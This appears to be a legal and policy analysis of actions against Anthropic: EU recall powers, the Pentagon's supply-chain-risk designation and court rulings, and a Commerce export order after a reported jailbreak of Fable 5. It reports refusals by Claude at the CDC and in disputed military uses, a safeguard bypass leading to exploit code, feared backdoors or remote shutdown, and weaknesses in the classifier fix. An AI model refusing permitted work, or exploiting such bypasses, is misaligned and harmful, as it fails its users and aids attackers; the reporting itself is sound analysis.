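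It is also unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the lawyers are right, the Commission can use its strongest powers only after a model's release, which is too late if the model does harm before then. Even if the official is right, it makes little sense to recall a model that no customer has received, and the Commission would need to demand better security during testing instead.

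### How much evidence precaution requires

A developer that challenged a recall would face European case law on uncertain dangers. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in September 2002. In 1998, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had withdrawn permission to use virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that using the drug posed no immediate risk to public health.

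Pfizer argued that the Council had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims (UNEP), but also set limits on what the authorities may do.

They must first assess how likely and how serious the harm is, as thoroughly as the circumstances allow and using the best science available. The assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but a measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture (both quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary in the German Law Journal). Politicians may reject their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give scientific reasons of comparable weight, as the court found the Council had done.

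The measure must also be proportionate. The judges considered whether the ban was clearly unsuitable, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the ban's disadvantages were out of proportion to its aim. Finally, the authorities must review a precautionary measure as knowledge grows. The Council's regulation required the Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000.

These limits are looser than they sound, because the court gave the Council wide discretion and looked only for manifest errors. American judges showed Congress similar deference over Kaspersky and TikTok. But the European judges examined the scientific record in detail, whereas the Kaspersky case ended before anyone had tested the facts. A company has a better chance of exposing a weak prediction when the government has to produce the research behind it.

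*Pfizer* concerned public health, so applying it to AI models would mean extending it by analogy. The court would probably accept a recall based on repeated tests in which a model helped design a dangerous virus, even if nobody knew how many users would attempt this. It would probably reject a recall based only on speculation about what a future version might do. The hard cases would involve a few alarming results that other testers could not reproduce.

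The case is less helpful for judging Article 5. Lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work partly because employees are in a weak position to refuse it, and no experiment can settle how much that should matter. Scientific evidence can help show whether the technology works, but the ban is largely a judgment about rights.

### A general ban or an order against one service

A general ban makes it hard for officials to favour or punish a particular company. French, American and Chinese developers of live facial recognition face the same rule, and they can read it before they invest. But lawmakers must describe the danger before they know what people will build. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.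 Only new legislation can change a badly drafted prohibition.

The Garante blocked ChatGPT ten days after the leak and replaced its general demand with specific conditions twelve days later. It could tailor those conditions to the faults it thought it had found. Its choice of target is harder to defend. OpenAI's technology remained available in Italy through Copilot, and no other EU data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. This difference in treatment may have been reasonable, because Copilot was trained on code and the leak involved ChatGPT. But many developers faced the legal question about training on personal data, and the Garante did not have to justify starting with OpenAI.

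Foreign developers with no EU establishment, like DeepSeek, are more exposed to such choices because they can face a separate order in every member state. A developer with an Irish subsidiary deals mainly with one authority, and the others can impose only temporary emergency measures. Opening an office in the EU therefore reduces a foreign developer's risk, but the developer must then accept closer supervision.

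The better method depends on the danger. A general ban suits a practice that is harmful whoever carries it out and has few good uses. An order suits a fault in one service, as long as the authority offers a way to fix it and a court can examine the facts soon afterwards. Article 93, as written, is probably the fairest of these methods. It combines some advantages of bans and orders, since a general law sets the procedure and the Commission applies it to one model on specific evidence.

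But the Commission still has to choose which models to investigate, because 36 evaluators cannot examine all of them. Publishing its criteria would make those choices easier to trust. Politics may also affect the choices, because the leading developers are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. The Commission might leave a dangerous American model alone to avoid a trade dispute, or act on thin evidence to look independent.

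## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, in March 2026 after the two sides failed to agree on a contract. The case against Anthropic did not depend on foreign control, whereas American judges upheld the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok largely because a foreign government could give each company orders. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's exclusion on much the same facts.

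### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

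These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who would decide how Claude could be used, rather than about a planned operation.

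Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to have to reach a supplier for permission during a war.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it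 is too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### Two posts and a four-page memo

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called his decision final.

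Officials wrote the justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, is dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the wording of a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, sought a role in approving operations and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

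The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Other agencies acted on Trump's post within days. The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Office of Personnel Management withdrew Claude. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons ordered teams to pause work that used Claude.

The effects also reached companies with no military work. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The forecast came from an interested party, and a court blocked most of the measures before anyone could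 test it. But trade associations for government contractors also reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

### An adversary or any person

Hegseth made two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. One law, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, grew out of congressional concern in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The other, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

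| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | national security systems | a wider range of information technology products |
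| Notice to the company before exclusion | not required by the statute | normally required |
| Result | unlawful (Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) | upheld 2 to 1 (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

The words "any person" allowed the government to act without calling Anthropic an adversary. Whether motive matters is still unclear, because "any person" could refer to anyone who commits sabotage. The difference between the last verbs in the two definitions, "subvert" and "manipulate", was at least as important. Subverting a system means working against its owner, but manipulating a product can simply mean controlling how it works.

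### California: no adversary, and a punishment for speech

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. Michael had reasoned that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that the company therefore met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin answered that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms. Anthropic had also stated its position openly, which would be unusual for a company planning sabotage.

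The government's technical case had also largely failed. Anthropic submitted evidence that an installed copy of Claude does not change on its own and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Any new version must pass the Pentagon's tests first. The government did not rebut this evidence and stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes, but conceded that this was equally true of other developers' models. According to Lin, the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it.

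She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then defend itself by proving it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the language of the two posts, their timing a day after Amodei's statement, and the complaints about the press in Michael's memo. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without identifying a supply chain risk. Michael's friendly email did not persuade her that the dispute was only about a contract. She inferred that one part of the government was pursuing a deal while another made a public example of the company.

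MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

### Washington: training as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit, which considered only the section 4713 designation, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon therefore continued to exclude Anthropic, while Lin's injunction protected the company's business with civilian agencies.

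The judges were visibly divided when they heard arguments in May. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. Their argument, as National Law Review and Anthropic's later petition describe it, runs roughly as follows:

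1. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate the design or operation of a product and so interfere with its function.
2. To manipulate something can mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it, without any bad intent.
3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which controls how the product works.
4. Those limits could deny the military a function it needs.
5. The Pentagon could therefore find a supply chain risk, whatever Anthropic's reasons for the limits.

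This reasoning avoided the factual problem that had defeated the government's case in California. Anthropic's lack of access to installed models no longer mattered, because training takes place before delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority distinguished Lin's decision without rejecting it. The majority accepted that she had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

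Henderson's dissent relied on a common rule of interpretation, that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts, so under this rule "otherwise manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion or deception. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not consistently imply bad intent. The list also includes "extract data", which somewhat supports the majority's reading, since people often extract data for ordinary reasons.

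The consequences favour Henderson's reading. National Law Review's analysis points out that a company that can cut off software for non-payment or change it through an update could also count as a supply chain risk. AI developers are even more exposed, because training a model to refuse some requests is a standard safeguard, which OpenAI uses for GPT-5.6. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers Anthropic's competitors too, and the Secretary decides which developers to exclude. He must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but these requirements restrain him only if courts examine his findings closely.

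The majority's theory also fits poorly with the dispute that led to the exclusion. Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not by itself have changed how Claude was trained. The best-documented refusals in the record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix that problem. A hearing could have established which military tasks, if any, the version built for national security customers would refuse.

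### Milder measures

Hegseth stated under both laws that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record to show that he or his staff had considered any. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that omitted this discussion, and Lin concluded that he had repeated the legal wording without doing the analysis.

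The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding under section 4713. It reasoned that he could choose a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. That is a sensible reason to prefer full removal, but if Lin described the record accurately, Hegseth had not compared the two options in writing before he acted. Requiring a written comparison does little good if a court can supply the reasoning afterwards.

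Instead of formally excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon could have ended its own contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. It could also have removed Claude first from the systems where an unexpected refusal would be most dangerous. The best argument for a formal exclusion is that military suppliers can build Claude into their own products, and the government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. But Michael did not mention this argument in his memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

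### Notice after the decision

Anthropic knew in February that Hegseth was threatening to designate it, but it did not see the reasons in Michael's memo until after it had sued. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required the government to disclose those reasons and hear the company's response before designating it. Officials may act without warning in an emergency, for instance to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before it disappears, but the government had not shown such urgency here. It later filed the whole record publicly, so a need for secrecy had not prevented it from giving notice either.

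The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider. It had received a decision by 4 June, about three months after the exclusion began, and the exclusion stayed in place. Section 4713 normally requires notice, but the majority treated the failure to give it as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

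That was probably true, but it is a poor excuse. Hegseth had publicly called the decision final four days before he signed the formal determination. An official who has made up his mind will always find a hearing useless, which is why notice is meant to come before he decides. The need for speed was not obvious either, since the Pentagon had negotiated for months and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more. In the majority's defence, nobody disputed the fact central to its theory, that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. A hearing would have been far more useful on the claims about backdoors and remote shutdown, which Anthropic could have corrected before Hegseth signed the determination.

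In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled in a similar case, over the Pentagon's labelling of the technology company Hesai as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, that decision required the government either to show a particular need for urgency or to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer first. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process.

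### Whether security was a pretext

The Pentagon's stated reason for excluding Anthropic would be a pretext if it hid the real one, such as objection to the company's advocacy on AI safety. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. It excluded the company when Anthropic refused a contract term.

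The timeline partly supports this. Hegseth tied his threat to that term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If the government really feared this, signing on 27 February would not have removed that fear.

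The refusal probably triggered the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's public stance probably made it so broad. A department worried only about its own systems would have had no reason to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude for its accounting. The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials sincerely feared sabotage. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

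The two courts reviewed different actions, which makes their rulings easier to reconcile. Lin reviewed the announcements of 27 February as well as a formal designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower order about military work. But the same officials made both designations in the same week, so a bad motive for one is at least some evidence of a bad motive for the other.

### A buyer or a government

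The Pentagon can buy from whomever it likes within the procurement rules, and neither court suggested otherwise. The legal blog Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon chose a rarely used law instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, it would have been acting as a customer. Barring contractors from using Claude in military work goes further, but a customer may also specify which parts a supplier can use. Trump's order is harder to describe as a customer's decision. It applied to the government's own purchases, but it permanently excluded Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security, which is close to formally debarring a contractor without the usual procedure. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and the military's suppliers was plainly an act of government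 power. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

American law gives the government more freedom to react to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because the government was trying to influence other companies as well as manage its own contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the extra freedom had applied. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that the government was acting as more than a customer, since an ordinary customer cannot force a company to sell.

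After both rulings, what survives of the exclusion mostly resembles a refusal to buy, but it reaches further than an ordinary refusal. According to National Law Review, contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that covers a human resources or accounting tool that supports the work indirectly. Some contractors may remove Claude from their whole business to be safe.

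The Pentagon also attached an official finding that Anthropic endangers national security, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the finding did much extra damage. It reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of the company's growth, because it came after her injunction had blocked most of the measures.

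### Whether the military can accept a supplier's limits

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that the military "needs full access" to models built into its sensitive systems (WFMD). This argument does not require Anthropic to be malicious, because a soldier whose system does not carry out an order is in the same danger whether the developer acted from conscience or spite. A contract also cannot anticipate every situation in a war.

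All of this is a good reason to buy from another company, but it does not show that the military needed a finding against Anthropic, except perhaps to keep Claude out of its contractors' products. A clause in its contracts with them might have done the same. The Pentagon would have to explain why such a clause wouldn't work, and it has not yet done so convincingly.

Critics object that the exclusion treats a safety restriction as evidence that the developer is dangerous. This would give developers a reason to drop restrictions the government dislikes, or at least to stop defending them in public. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Developers also face pressure when their safeguards appear too weak, as in the June order against Anthropic over a reported jailbreak.

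The majority answers that section 4713 is about what a product does, so a designation does not accuse the supplier of anything. That is a fair reading of the legal finding, but few customers are likely to make the distinction when the President has accused the company of endangering American lives. The majority's reading also leaves a cautious developer with no defence. If motive is irrelevant, it does not help Anthropic to show that it adopted a restriction in good faith, or even that the restriction prevents accidents. A court could protect the military without going this far by requiring the Pentagon to name a function it needs that the restriction blocks, and to explain why changing suppliers would not solve the problem.

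### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also accused the majority of turning a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

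On 18 November, the government opposed the request for rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

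In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her permanent injunction was still in force in October, when National Law Review reported no further action in that case. Contractors therefore had to treat the section 4713 exclusion as binding even though Lin had struck down the parallel exclusion.

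## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Pentagon stopped the military and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Three months later, a Commerce Department order cut off private customers worldwide from the company's two newest models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Release, shutdown and return

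Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work, as an earlier version had. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a single anonymous source close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

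At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by midnight it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

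A second letter, on 26 June, partly restored access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress". He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

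Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners would get Mythos 5.

The more dangerous model, Mythos 5, therefore came back first. This is understandable, because Commerce could name each organisation that would use it, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

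### "Is informed" letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this through public rules, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a specific item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation.

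Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They usually concern particular customers, and public restrictions often follow. The June letter was unusual because it applied to every foreign national, defined as anyone except American citizens and lawful residents. It therefore covered even an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

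Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

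Neither provision fits the order well. The first allows a private letter, but it concerns the military intelligence of particular countries, and the order covered all foreigners, including Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person.

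The second provision is not tied to any country, but it may require more procedure. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments. He may be right about the first provision, but his explanation does not obviously answer the members' question about the second.

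Lutnick's letter also did little to explain the danger. He warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he did not say what those users could do with them. The parts of the letter that journalists reported do not mention the jailbreak, which Anthropic learned about orally.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair some code, a server runs the model and returns an answer. The programmer never receives the model's weights or source code. To restrict this exchange under export law, Commerce has to show that something it controls went abroad, or that Anthropic released it to a foreigner.

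Release matters because, under the "deemed exports" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model is a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

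BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lawyers take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. But legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions.

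Commerce's best reply is that competitors can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers a controlled release if the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code one. This is a persuasive reading of the present rules, though rules for ordinary software may be a poor guide to a product that rivals can copy by questioning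 it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use something the rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not limit the order to dangerous answers or identify a controlled item that such answers would help someone build.

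The order's legal basis was strongest where it applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because giving someone the weights probably counts as a release under export law. Rozenshtein pointed out that these engineers might be among the people the company needed to fix the problem. Applying the order to them could therefore delay a repair.

Rozenshtein considered the government's authority at least plausible on its face, unlike its attempt to call Anthropic a supply chain risk. That seems fair for a control on the weights. But banning every foreigner from using the model required Commerce to abandon its long-standing position on cloud software, which it did without a public explanation.

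### The customer that sued

On 23 June a small Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion makes software that drafts court documents and had been building its product on Fable 5. It employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, so the order would have restricted its staff even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model running for Americans.

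Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). It asked the court to cancel the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

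A plaintiff seeking an urgent injunction has a strong incentive to describe its losses that way. Still, nobody had accused Legion or its Canadian staff of anything, and they lost, without notice, a tool they were paying for.

The case ended before a judge ruled on the order. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The withdrawal of the controls came only a week after the complaint. An exclusion this short can easily end before a court reviews it, and the government can still rely on a legal theory that no court has tested.

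Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and a company that needs a licence has a strong reason not to sue the department that grants it.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a somewhat more serious account, in which the model, after the bypass, identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

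Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic's account is the only source for these results. The company doesn't say how often each model succeeded, and outsiders would need the Amazon report to repeat the comparison.

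Some independent experts supported Anthropic's general point. The chief executive of a cybersecurity company, who saw the findings, told Fortune (2026) that the research had not been geared towards attacks. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their letter is evidence of professional opinion, but it cannot replace a test of the safeguards.

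The administration described a much more serious failure. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant. But no test results supporting this account appear to be public.

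Kessler gave the fullest official explanation of the order to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial models with their developers.

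CAISI's view of Fable 5 is known only through Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Even so, strong safeguards may be too weak for a very capable model, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the shutdown. CAISI could resolve this by publishing its results, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that officials told it in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

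The Amazon report may not have been the whole reason for the order. It does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and can be used without jailbreaking Fable 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That fear would explain the concern with foreign intelligence much better than a jailbreak does. If it was the real reason, Anthropic spent two weeks fixing a different problem. But the report about Mythos had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

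### How much risk the jailbreak added

Hoefer separates two ways of deciding when to control a model. Officials can apply an added-risk test, restricting a model only if it gives an adversary something new, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding fails the added-risk test, because Chinese military intelligence could have found the same flaws with a Chinese model. The order would then have removed almost none of the expected harm from that jailbreak.

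By Anthropic's own evidence, the change that brought Fable 5 back did little for security and made the product slightly worse. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

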